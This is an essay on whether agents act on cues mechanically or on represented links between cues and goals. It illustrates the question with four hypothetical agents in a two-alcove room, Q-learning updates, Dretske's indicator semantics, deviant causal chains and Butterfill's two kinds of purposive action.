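# Mechanistic reasons and represented reasons: does an agent act on a cue, or on what it takes the cue to mean for its goal?

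## Why agents can do the same thing for different reasons

Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers use the word *agent* for anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a neural network that has learned to play a game. Two agents can behave identically for different reasons. One animal might approach a light because light triggers approach, while another does so because it wants food and takes the light as a sign of food. As long as food keeps turning up under lights, an observer will struggle to tell these animals apart, but their behavior will differ when conditions change.

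The animal that approaches simply because light triggers the movement has a *mechanistic reason* for approaching. A perceived feature causes the action without the animal representing how that feature bears on a goal. The animal that takes the light as a sign has a *represented reason*. It represents a relation between the feature and its goal, and that representation helps cause the action. These are descriptive labels, not established terms, and the animal with the represented reason is also a mechanism, but one with more parts. Other writers make similar distinctions using other terms. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, starts from a standard philosophical division between response behaviour, which learned associations explain, and purposive action, which makes sense only by reference to the agent's purpose. Nicholas Shea separates outcome-directedness, which concerns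 behaviour alone, from goal-directedness, which requires real internal representations. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea applies this distinction to AI systems.

The same puzzle comes up with people. In one of Butterfill's examples, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. He may do it because she likes lilies, or because she appreciates any gift of flowers. Watching him buy the lilies won't settle which, but seeing what he does in a shop that sells only tulips might. Butterfill asks what would have had to be different for Ashwin to have acted for reasons other than his actual ones.

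### A room with two alcoves

A room has two alcoves. Each day a keeper puts food in one of them and lights a lamp in one of them. The food is in the lit alcove with probability 0.9 and in the dark alcove with probability 0.1. Food is worth 1 to an agent that wants it, and walking to either alcove subtracts 0.2.

When an agent detects the lamp, it enters an internal state, its *percept* of the light. The light itself is a *goal correlate*, or cue, meaning a feature that tends to occur together with what the agent seeks, or with what training or selection shaped it to obtain. The psychologist Egon Brunswik held that no cue is perfectly reliable. His *Psychology as a Science of Objective Relations* (1937) mentions a study of his own, unpublished at the time, in which rats told apart even fairly small differences in the probability of success.

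*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) usefully describes a goal as a cognitive state that combines flexibly with knowledge of the world to steer behaviour. This distinguishes goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour at all, and from habits, which may not be rational.

A *representation* is an internal state that stands in for some condition, that the agent's other processes use in place of the condition itself, and that can be wrong. The possibility of error helps distinguish an agent that takes the light as a sign of food from one that the light merely triggers. Correlation can't distinguish them, because any agent's percept of the lamp correlates with food at 0.9, whether or not the agent has any notion of food. If the keeper secretly reverses the arrangement, both agents waste a walk to the lit alcove. The first does so because it mistakenly represents that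 alcove as the likely place for food, while the second isn't mistaken about anything.

### Four agents that walk to the light

**Agent A** has a *direct cue response*, a link from percept to behaviour that involves no representation of a goal. For example, A might turn until the light is straight ahead, then step forward. A is close to what psychologists call a creature of habit. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, describe habits as learned behaviours that context cues trigger directly and that are insensitive to short-term changes in goals.

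**Agent B** values the light. For B, the light is a *valued cue*, a correlate that the agent has come to pursue flexibly and for its own sake. Suppose reaching a lit alcove is worth 1 to B and food is worth nothing. B then gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the lit alcove and −0.2 from the dark one.

**Agent C** wants food and represents the light as a sign of food. C calculates 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the lit alcove and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for the dark one. Staying put yields 0, so C walks to the light.

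**Agent D** has A's link and also knows everything C knows: the odds, the value of food, and the effort of the walk. But here that knowledge is an *idle representation*, one that the agent has but that does not affect the action in question. It could still affect other actions, such as giving good directions to the food if D could talk.

C's arithmetic is an instance of a general rule. For each available action, take every outcome it might have, multiply the probability of that outcome given the action by the outcome's value, add up the products, and subtract the action's cost. Then choose the action with the highest total:

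value of action *a* = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*) − cost(*a*)

Here *o* ranges over the outcomes and U(*o*) is how much the agent values each. This is expected utility theory, except that the theory's usual formula counts cost as part of the outcomes instead of giving it a separate term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the theory with an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it at home means either getting wet, worth 0, or walking dry and free, worth 10. Taking it has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would be better, with an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4.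 An agent that follows this rule therefore has to weigh how much it values each outcome, not just rank them.

An agent counts as C if its odds and its values are separate, so that changing either one changes what it does. It doesn't have to calculate explicitly. A stock of good routines doesn't work this way, as Abel and Ho illustrate with a rat looking for cheese. The rat might know the best route that takes in a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best route that takes in the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging those routes could send it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combines the goals first, and then works out a route, collects all three.

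### Four changes to the room

In the original room all four agents walk to the light every day. The table gives what each does after a single change.

| Change | A: direct cue response | B: values the light | C: wants food, takes light as its sign | D: A's link plus idle knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food becomes worthless | Walks to the light | Walks to the light | Stays put | Walks to the light |
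| Agent watches the keeper move the food to the dark alcove | Walks to the light | Walks to the light | Walks to the dark alcove | Walks to the light |
| A barrier forces a first move away from the light | Gets stuck | Goes round | Goes round | Gets stuck |
| A switch can light an alcove that the agent knows is empty | Ignores the switch | Presses it and walks to the light | Ignores the switch | Ignores the switch |

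If the food is worthless (0 in place of 1), both alcoves are worth −0.2 to C, so it stays put. This is a *devaluation test*, in which psychologists make an outcome worthless to the agent and check whether it still does what used to produce that outcome. The test can mislead if the food has lost only some of its value. At half value, C still gets 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 from walking, so it walks, just as A does. C stays home only once the food is worth less than about 0.22. C also has to know that the food has lost its value. Butterfill describes rats that developed an aversion to sugar solution because of an illness, but kept pressing a lever for it until they encountered the solution again.

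In the *moved food* case, C has seen where the food went, so the dark alcove is now worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the lit one −0.2. The lamp looks the same to C, but its light is no longer informative because C has better evidence. In a similar test, the *omission test*, responding to a cue cancels the reward the cue predicts. If the keeper took the food away every time the agent stepped toward the lamp, C would learn to hold back, while A would keep walking.

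In the barrier test, suppose the way round doubles the cost to 0.4. C still gets 0.5 from making the trip and B gets 0.6, so both set off in what looks like the wrong direction. A turns toward the light, steps forward, and ends up pressed against the barrier. This is probably the weakest of the four tests, because adding "when blocked, follow the wall" to A's link would get A round too, without A representing anything new.

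In the switch case, both lamps are off, and the agent has looked into both alcoves and found them empty. A switch lights one of the lamps, and pressing it subtracts 0.1 for the effort. B presses because it gets 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. C doesn't press, because lighting the lamp would leave the alcove empty. A and D don't press either, because they have no light to respond to and nothing in their link concerns switches.

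Sorting the agents by behaviour takes two of these changes. Any two will work except making the food worthless and moving it, because each of those separates only C from the others. Even all four changes together leave A and D in the same group.

### Four cases behind one question

An agent can both follow a cue and pursue a goal. Agent B does, because for B the cue *is* the goal. B goes round barriers and operates switches, so there is at least as much reason to say that B is pursuing something as there is for C. B even acts on represented reasons, since it represents the switch as a way of getting light, but it has no concern with food. If training rewarded B for finding food, then its skilful trips to lamps over empty alcoves are *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of something other than what training rewarded. A fits that description poorly, because getting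 stuck at the barrier shows little competence. Yet a devaluation test alone would give the same result for A and B.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information out of a network's internal activity. A probe would correctly find the relation between light and food in both C and D. After the keeper moves the food, it would even find that D has updated its knowledge correctly, although D still walks to the light. A probe can therefore distinguish D from A, and behaviour can distinguish D from C, but neither is enough to identify D by itself. The direct test is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of the world or of the agent's internals, made to see what depends on it. Overwriting the stored odds changes C's path but not D's.

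People do this kind of thing too, though D may look contrived. Butterfill imagines Richard, who wants a subordinate's good opinion and favours her because he believes she is wealthy. Richard also believes that favouritism does not impress wealthy people, but he can't help himself. In another example, Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger Ayesha, knowing that bad driving won't impress her. Both men know how their actions bear on their goals, but this knowledge doesn't guide what they do. Unlike D, they know things that count against their actions, so the failure is plain to anyone who learns what they believe. In the original room, D's knowledge supports walking to the light, so D's failure to use it doesn't show until something changes.

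Under strong assumptions, unlimited behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists these assumptions: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer free to design those environments and test the agent in them. They rule out A and D. An observer who insisted that A was pursuing some goal optimally would have to credit it with an odd one, like facing the light and pushing.

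The four agents are also pure types, and real agents may well be mixtures. Butterfill points out in *Lecture 02* of a course on behavioural science that a habitual process and a goal-directed one can guide a single action at the same time. A rat that presses a lever less often after devaluation, but doesn't stop, seems to be influenced by both. In the alcoves, a mixture of A and C would likewise walk to the light on some days and stay home on others.

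Butterfill sets a stricter standard, which C does not meet. He reserves "actions done for reasons" for agents that are aware of their reasons *as* reasons and act partly because of that awareness. He doubts that rats can do this, though he thinks their actions can be purposive. C only has to represent that light goes with food and act partly because of that representation, whether or not it considers its conduct justified.

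### Evidence of food and means to food

C's 0.9 combines two relations. The light is *evidence* that food is in the alcove, and walking there is a *means* of getting whatever is in it. The means relation is easy to miss because, in the example, walking to the alcove always gets the food if it is there. Suppose the alcove's door jams half the time. The light is still equally good evidence, but the walk is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. Or suppose the door works and the keeper lights a lamp at random. Walking still gets any food that is there, but a walk to either alcove is now worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so C has no reason to prefer one over the other.

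*Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) collects passages in which Brunswik describes two places where the environment is only probabilistically dependable: between distant objects and the cues they give off, and between an organism's responses, or means, and their more remote results. He called the imperfect correlation in either place *ecological validity*, and in perception he distinguished it from *utilization*, the use the organism makes of its cues. The 0.9 is a fact about the keeper, and A and C show how much agents can differ in their use of the lamp while that number stays fixed.

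*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises the contrast using diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. An observation is *material* if losing it would lower the best result the agent could get. Assuming the keeper favours neither alcove, the lamp is material to an agent that wants food, because the agent can get 0.7 with it and only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 without it. The lamp also has a *response incentive*, which means that every optimal policy would respond to some change in it. A variable has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent can gain by influencing it, which requires a causal path from the decision, through the variable, to what the agent values. No such path runs through the lamp when the agent values food, because lighting the lamp puts no food anywhere, but the switch provides one when the agent values light. However, these definitions describe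 what a situation rewards, not what an agent has inside. In the original room, A responds to the lamp exactly as an optimal policy would.

The difference between evidence and means also explains why the switch test requires the agent to *know* the alcove is empty. Suppose instead that both lamps are off, the food is equally likely to be in either alcove, and the switch lights the left one. An agent that applies its 0.9 to any lit alcove expects 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 from pressing the switch and walking left, against 0.3 from walking to either alcove in the dark. It therefore presses the switch, as B would, even though its goal is food, because it has mistaken a sign of food for a way of producing it. An agent that distinguishes the two sees that pressing the switch leaves the odds at one half. It expects only 0.2 from pressing and walking left, so it doesn't press.

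Decision theorists disagree about a more refined version of this. The rule that C follows uses the probability of an outcome *given* an action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two readings of that phrase. Evidential decision theory reads it as ordinary conditional probability, meaning how likely the outcome is once we learn that the agent took the action. Causal decision theory starts from how likely each state of the world is and asks what the action would bring about in each. An evidential reasoner can avoid the switch trap by noting that it, not the keeper, lit the lamp, but it has no such way out of Newcomb's problem. There, a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would turn down a second, open box containing $1,000. Turning down the open box is excellent evidence that the million is there but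 does nothing to put it there, so the evidential reading favours turning it down and the causal reading favours taking both boxes. The two readings agree when, among other things, the act is probabilistically independent of the state of the world. That holds in the original room, because once C has seen the lamp, its walk gives no further evidence about where the keeper put the food, and the lit alcove comes to 0.7 on either reading.

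## How a cue comes to drive action without being represented as a sign of the goal

In the original room, agent C calculates that walking to the light is worth 0.7. Agent A makes no such calculation, yet it walks to the same alcove and eats just as often. The classic explanation of how an agent comes to act like A is Thorndike's law of effect. Butterfill's lecture *Instrumental Actions* divides the law into two claims. First, when an action in the presence of a stimulus brings a reward, the connection between stimulus and action gets stronger. Second, once the connection is strong enough, the stimulus causes the action. Neither claim requires the agent to store what the reward was.

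### One update, worked through

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, makes this precise. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) treats "model-free" learning as a modern version of Thorndike's law. The agent estimates the value of each action from experience and tends to choose actions with higher values, without ever modelling how its environment works. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and revises it after each action:

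Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number it has stored for any action there. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count. The bracketed term measures surprise, the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old stored number, and the learning rate α sets how far each surprise moves that number.

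Suppose A's walk has two moves. A sets out when it sees the lamp across the room, and steps in when it reaches the alcove's threshold. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and food adds 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. All the numbers start at 0, and those for other actions stay at 0.

On day 1, the value of setting out becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0 − 0) = −0.05. Stepping in leads to food, so its value becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0 − 0) = 0.45. An agent that always took the action with the highest value would now stay home, which is why learners of this kind also try other actions now and then. If A sets out on day 2, the threshold ahead is worth 0.45, and the value of setting out rises to −0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.45 + 0.05) = 0.15.

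| Day | Food in the lit alcove? | Value of setting out | Value of stepping in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 4 | No | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The value of setting out rises on day 4 even though A finds no food, because A updates that value on reaching the threshold, before discovering that the alcove is empty.

If the learning rate shrinks gradually, A's numbers settle at 0.8 for stepping in and 0.7 for setting out. C also calculates 0.7 for setting out, but it stores the odds, the value of the food and the cost separately, while A stores only the combined value. A would have ended up with the same 0.7 if the food were worth 0.9 and always there, or worth 1.8 and there half the time, so nobody could work out the food's value or the odds from A's number.

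The odds still explain why A has that number. If the keeper had lit lamps at random, both alcoves would have ended up with the same number, and the lamp wouldn't have influenced where A went. So a full explanation of A's behaviour has to mention the correlation between light and food, even though A doesn't store that correlation.

Now suppose the food becomes worthless and A goes on learning, with α back at 0.5. On the first day the value of setting out doesn't change, because the threshold still has its old value. It then falls to 0.48, 0.25 and 0.08. On the fifth day A sets out but turns back at the threshold, and after that it stays home. A in the previous section had finished learning, so it would have kept walking indefinitely. C stays home from the first day if it knows about the change. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a model-free learner can't adjust to a change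 until it has directly experienced the consequences.

This isn't always a handicap. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that the best policy stays the same if every reward changes in the same way, such as by doubling. Stored values can therefore guide an animal well across a wide range of motivational states, but they guide it badly when one reward changes and the others don't.

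A's 0.7 may represent how rewarding walking is, since it can be wrong, as it was for several days after the food lost its value. But it doesn't record what the reward is or why walking brings it, so it can't represent how the light is related to food. A could also work without this number, since Thorndike's law requires only a connection with a certain strength.

Model-free learning can also help to produce an agent like B, which pursues the light for its own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes two steps. First, learning gives a neutral stimulus (here, the lamp) a stored value, much as it gave one to A's arrival at the threshold. Later, when the agent is deciding what to do, that value counts as a reward in its own right.

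### Dretske's account

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of belief on links like A's in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). When a rat presses a lever because a light has come on, the light produces an internal state that moves the rat's paw. Dretske calls the light the *triggering cause* of the press. The *structuring cause* is whatever in the rat's past made that state lead to pressing rather than to scratching or to nothing.

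*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the difference with a friend's garage door that opens when the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. A visitor could understand this and still wonder why anyone would wire a thermostat to a garage door. Maybe it lets the dog out in warm weather, or maybe it was a joke.

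Dretske's account of representation starts with *indication*. An internal state indicates a condition when the two go together reliably, as a wide tree ring goes with a year of vigorous growth. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the required reliability as a probability of one, against fixed background conditions. Before training, the rat already has states that indicate the light, but none of them makes it press. Eventually it happens to press while the light is on and gets food, whereas pressing in the dark brings nothing. Over time the reward *recruits* a state that indicates the light, giving it control over pressing. Because the state gained this control by indicating the light, indicating the light is now its *function*. It can fail at that function, and so it can misrepresent. Dretske counts it as a representation and a simple kind of belief. He identifies a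 pure desire for some reward with the tendency to form such links between indicator states and actions when the actions produce that reward.

Something like recruitment happens in nervous systems. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. That neuron then produced a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. Learning had strengthened the existing synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron instead of growing a new one. This makes no difference to Dretske, as long as what the neuron indicated explains why its connection was strengthened and its neighbours' were not. The experiment is only indirect evidence about lever pressing, though, because the shock came regardless of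 what the animal did.

By Dretske's standard, A's percept of the lamp is a representation too. Walking led to food when the lamp was lit, so the percept came to control walking. The percept has the function of indicating the lamp, or at a stretch the food, but nothing in A has the function of indicating that light goes with food. That fact shaped A's learning through the keeper's routine. C differs from A because it stores the fact, so it can believe that light usually means food while the lamps are off, or while it looks at a lit alcove that it knows is empty.

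### Whether meaning explains the link

Ludwig's main objection to Dretske is about timing. A state acquires its function only by coming to control a movement, so its link to that movement already exists by the time the state represents anything. The link exists because the state *used to indicate* something. Dretske replied that citing what a state represents at least points to the features that did the causing. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just cite those features. And if representing something only meant having indicated it in the past, almost everything would be a representation, because almost anything that lasts has indicated something.

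Hofmann and Schulte (2014) go further in *The structuring causes of behavior*, arguing that the real structuring cause is which conditions actually occurred together, not past indication. A's numbers seem to support this. Suppose the keeper had placed the lamp by tossing a coin, and over those four days the coin happened to match the food just as often. The lamp would have indicated nothing about food, but A's table would have had exactly the same entries. The correlation still matters indirectly, because a reliable keeper makes such a run of days much more likely.

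A cue can also lead to enough reward for an agent to learn to act on it without being reliable enough to indicate that reward. Suppose food appears on only three days in ten, always under the lamp. Walking to the light is then worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is more than staying put is worth, so A would learn to do it even though the alcove is usually empty. The percept would have come to cause walking because of the light's connection with food, but it wouldn't come close to indicating food by Dretske's standard. Dretske could answer that the percept indicates the light almost perfectly, but I think he would then, in effect, have to give up the claim that it is about food.

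According to the abstract of *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics complained that Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not what a state's meaning contributes each time someone acts. C's stored odds do contribute each time, because if they change this morning, C walks somewhere else this morning. Ludwig makes the related point that what a belief does depends on what else the person believes and wants. A timid person who believes you have insulted him might do nothing, while an angry one might hit you or plot to embarrass you in public. A link between a belief and one kind of movement leaves out this dependence on other beliefs and desires.

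One objection to Dretske's comparison with thermostats is that indication isn't what makes the metal strip useful. A strip that warmed up with the room but kept its shape would respond to temperature just as reliably, yet it would never switch on the furnace. The manufacturer needs a strip whose bend varies systematically with temperature. Dretske can fairly reply that the bend itself is the indicator.

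*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to comparing thermostats with people at all. Dretske likens a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the room has cooled to a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. The article points out that Dutch has two words for "because" that each fit only one of these cases, *doordat* for the thermostat and *aangezien* for the duke, since only the duke can consider what to do. This is decent evidence that speakers see a difference, but it doesn't show that reasons aren't causes. C weighs its options, at least in a thin sense, and its stored odds still cause its walk.

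### Prey, or a small dark thing?

Even if a recruited percept represents something, it is hard to say what. When a frog snaps at a fly, for example, its detector might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. Philosophers often discuss this case, which Fodor calls an "edifying fable" in *Against Darwinism*.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, asks the same question about dragonflies. They have neurons that fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction through the right part of the visual field. The dragonfly then quickly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. If we pretend that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the neurons might represent a mosquito, something nutritious or a black dot, and any of these could explain why natural selection favoured the neurons.

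Artiga separates two sources of the problem. First, the signal's content could be any of several stages on the causal path, from the mosquito itself to the pattern of light on the retina. Second, the mosquito is small, nutritious and free of poison, and all of these properties are relevant. The philosopher Ruth Millikan tries to solve the problem by looking at the system that uses the signal. The dragonfly's motor system has succeeded in the past because a mosquito was there, whatever the light on the retina was like, so on her account the signal represents the mosquito rather than the light. But the motor system also needed the mosquito to be nutritious and small enough, and Artiga finds no basis in Millikan's approach for choosing between those properties.

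Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, explains Dretske's own solution using bacteria that swim toward magnetic north. This takes them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A magnet held nearby can draw them up into that water, and it is unclear whether their sensor is then wrong about oxygen or right about magnetism. Dretske thought that the question has an answer in more complex organisms. If either magnetism or bright light could set off the escape, neither cue would be necessary, so the internal state would be about the oxygen. If the organism could also learn new cues, the state couldn't be about "magnetism or bright light" either, because the list of cues would keep changing while the content stayed the same. On this view, there is little reason to say that A's percept is about food, because A has only one route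 to food and a link for only that route.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a further difficulty with learning, Fodor's objection that nothing in nature marks the end of training. Suppose an animal learns to recognise dogs, and then a fox sets off the same internal state. The fox would have set it off during training too, so although we would like to call this a mistake, perhaps the animal learned to recognise "dog or fox" and is correct.

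Lockery and Stich raise a similar worry using birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies, and then also avoid viceroys, which look the same but taste fine. If the bird's internal state represents only the butterflies that taste bad, then by the same logic a rat whose presses are only sometimes rewarded represents only the flashes of light that are followed by a reward. That leaves its pressing at the other flashes unexplained. But if the state represents everything that triggers it, it can never be wrong. The same choice applies to A's percept, which either represents food and is wrong one day in ten, or represents a lit lamp and is right every day. If we say that A isn't mistaken when the keeper reverses the arrangement, we are taking its percept to represent the lamp.

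In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) lists conditions that accompany the rat's internal state: the light is on, the switch that powers the lever is closed, and pressing the lever will now produce food. He sees no way to tell which of these the state has the function of indicating. If it is the last, the rat represents pressing as a means to food, which would bring A closer to C. But the state still comes and goes with the light, and all it does is make the rat press. The rat can't combine it with the discovery that food has lost its value, or use it to choose something other than pressing. So even on this generous reading, the rat doesn't act on a relation between light and food in the way that C does.

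An observer can infer more about the goal from C's behaviour, because the worthless-food and moved-food tests make "lit lamp" a poor description of what C wants. The tests don't fully settle what the goal is, since they wouldn't distinguish an agent that wants food from one that wants calories.

### Plans that become habits

A link like A's can also come from planning rather than trial and error. C might work out the best route on its first day, repeat it for a year, and end up setting off at the sight of the lamp without working anything out. This saves effort, because looking up a stored answer takes less computation than searching through possible futures. Similarly, a game-playing program could search for the best move every turn, and a second program could play identically by looking up its moves in an enormous table that the first had filled in.

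C's new habit has the same triggering cause as A's link but a different structuring cause. A's link formed because light and food occurred together over a run of days, while C's habit formed because C made a plan in which it represented the light as a sign of food. C had a represented reason when it made the plan, but it no longer has one if that representation has stopped affecting what it does. C may well still know that light goes with food, in which case it has become agent D, whose knowledge doesn't affect what it does. This may be one of the more common ways agents like D arise.

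A single action can also combine planning and habit. Some researchers propose that animals and people plan a sequence of subgoals and run stored chains of movements to get from one to the next. For example, an agent might decide each morning whether to visit the lit alcove, but make the walk itself as one stored chain. It would stay home if it learned before setting out that the food was worthless, but if it learned this halfway across the room, it would finish the walk and use the information only at its next decision.

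### Acting for an outcome because of the past

Butterfill argues in *Instrumental Actions* that a habitual action is still directed to an outcome. A's link got stronger because walking to the light led to food. Habitual processes exist to let agents keep bringing about such rewarding outcomes. So when the link makes A walk today, A walks *in order to* get food, whatever it currently believes or wants.

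Evolution may well have given animals habits for the reason claimed, and A's walk could then have a purpose in roughly the sense that a heartbeat does. A could still have only a mechanistic reason, because it doesn't have to represent that purpose. But since the purpose comes from the past, it remains after the food becomes worthless, and A is then still walking in order to get something it has no use for.

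An exact copy of A with no past would also lack the purpose. Ludwig uses a similar case against Dretske, arguing that even if we were convinced someone had existed for only five minutes, we would readily explain their actions by citing their reasons. That seems right for a five-minute-old C, which would have its odds and values and act on them. A five-minute-old A would also walk to the light, but food would not be the purpose of the walk, because A would have no history of reward.

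## How representing a cue as a sign of the goal can cause an action

Saying that C acts on its odds and values assumes that reasons can be causes. Many philosophers denied this in the 1950s and early 1960s, but Donald Davidson defended it in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). On his account, a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, toward actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Together, these mental states cause the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that flipping the switch will turn on the light. If the light happens to warn a prowler, the same hand movement has also warned the prowler, but the man's reason explains that movement only as a way of getting light.

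Davidson argued that reasons cause actions, against opponents who thought that giving a reason only redescribes an action. On their view, once we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we understand what he is doing without learning of any cause. Davidson answered that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without doing it for that reason. The driver might have had every reason to signal but raised his arm to wave to a friend. Davidson saw no better way to account for the difference than to say that the driver's reason for waving caused the movement and his reason for signalling didn't.

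Singh's *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* describes a similar case. Jordy knows that volunteering at a charity would help others, and that this counts in favour of doing it, but he volunteers to impress someone he is attracted to. Like D's knowledge about food, his knowledge about helping others plays no part in causing his action.

But Singh disagrees with Davidson about what reasons are, and concludes that a reason is *what* the agent represents, whether true or false. Singh argues that a reason isn't a state of mind, because we sometimes act for good reasons, and what makes a reason good is normally a fact about the world. It can't simply be the fact either, because an agent can have a reason when there is no such fact. Alice, for example, takes allergy medicine because she wrongly believes that she is having an allergic reaction. The term "represented reason"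 fits this view. C's reason is the relation between light and food, and C's representation of that relation causes the action. If the keeper secretly reverses the arrangement overnight, C walks to the lit alcove for the same reason as the day before.

### When a reason causes an action in the wrong way

Ten years later, Davidson argued that causing the action isn't enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to escape the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would let him do so. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand loosens. As Brewer points out, the belief and desire cause the climber to let go and give him a reason to, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

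Some deviant chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested requiring the events to match the agent's plan, at least roughly. This rules out the pig case, because the stampede wasn't part of the plan. It doesn't rule out the climber case, because the climber's hold loosened and he lost the weight, exactly as in his thought. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, locates the problem earlier, in the fact that the immediate cause is the climber's awareness of the thought.

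The climber would even pass the basic tests for an agent like C. If he stopped believing that loosening his hold would free him, or stopped wanting to be free, the dreadful thought would go away and he would keep his grip. So his movement depends on both his belief and his desire, as C's walk does. But his movement lacks *fit*. Suppose a clamp on his belt held the rope, and he knew he could free himself only by pulling a cord. The thought would be just as dreadful and his fingers would slacken just the same, but he would not pull the cord.

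The same thing could happen in the alcoves. Suppose the floor slopes steeply down to the lit alcove, and C gets so excited when it works out where the food is that it loses its footing and slides in. If C had worked out that the food was in the dark alcove, it would have been just as excited and would still have slid into the lit one. C represents the light as a sign of food, and that representation causes the movement, but C hasn't gone to the light for that reason.

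A representation therefore causes an action "in the right way" only if a different representation of where the goal was or how to reach it would have led the agent to act differently, in a way that suited that representation. C's ordinary walk meets this condition, but the slide and the slackened grip do not.

The condition probably isn't a complete definition. It would be met if a meddler read the climber's thoughts and moved the climber's limbs to match them, yet we would hesitate to say that the climber was acting. Davidson at first expected to find a definition that didn't presuppose the idea of acting for a reason, but later despaired of it. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends that pessimism, arguing that any attempt to specify the right sort of causal history is hopeless and even harmful. But we can tell C's walk from C's slide without a complete definition,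 by changing what C believes about the food and seeing whether C's movement changes.

### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

The climber's belief causes his movement without making it something he does for a reason. Butterfill argues that what would make it so differs for two kinds of purposive action. *Information-based but unreflective* actions occur because they are in fact reasonable. The agent cares about the outcome and fits its behaviour to it, but needn't care whether that behaviour is reasonable, or even be able to think about the question. *Actions done for reasons* occur partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable.

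A single person can do both. Suppose you notice that the last bus is about to leave, and you run. You might be running to reach the bus before it goes, or so that the driver will see you and wait. Butterfill thinks it more likely that you feel only dismay at the thought of missing it, although there may still be a particular consideration without which you wouldn't have run. In another of his examples, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows her purpose, but not at first why a kiss should console anyone. She works it out and carries on kissing him, now partly because she finds the action reasonable.

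Butterfill reaches this division through a dispute over what determines an agent's reason. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. He could justify the purchase by the fact that she likes lilies or by the fact that she appreciates any gift of flowers. Those Butterfill calls *Mentalists* hold that Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these is his reason. If he acts on the belief that Sarah likes lilies, then her liking lilies is his reason. *Teleologists* hold that the function of his action determines it. On their view, his reason is whatever has to be true for the action to achieve his purpose in the normal way. Ruth Millikan identifies this condition by looking at history. Earlier gifts of lilies cheered people up because the recipients liked lilies, and those successes explain why Ashwin is buying lilies now. Rowland Stout instead identifies it by asking what would make this type of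 action suited, in theory, to its purpose.

A simple Teleologist and a Mentalist would disagree about Ashwin's reason if lilies worked in the past because people liked lilies, but he believes that any flowers would have worked. The Teleologist would say that he is acting on Sarah's liking for lilies, and the Mentalist would say that he is acting on her appreciation of flowers. The Mentalist seems right if Ashwin would happily buy tulips in a shop without lilies. But Millikan's full theory concerns a general mechanism for combining beliefs and desires, and it defines a belief's content by the conditions under which all the actions the belief causes normally succeed. Ashwin's belief would lead him to buy tulips as readily as lilies, so a Teleologist can also say that it is about flowers in general.

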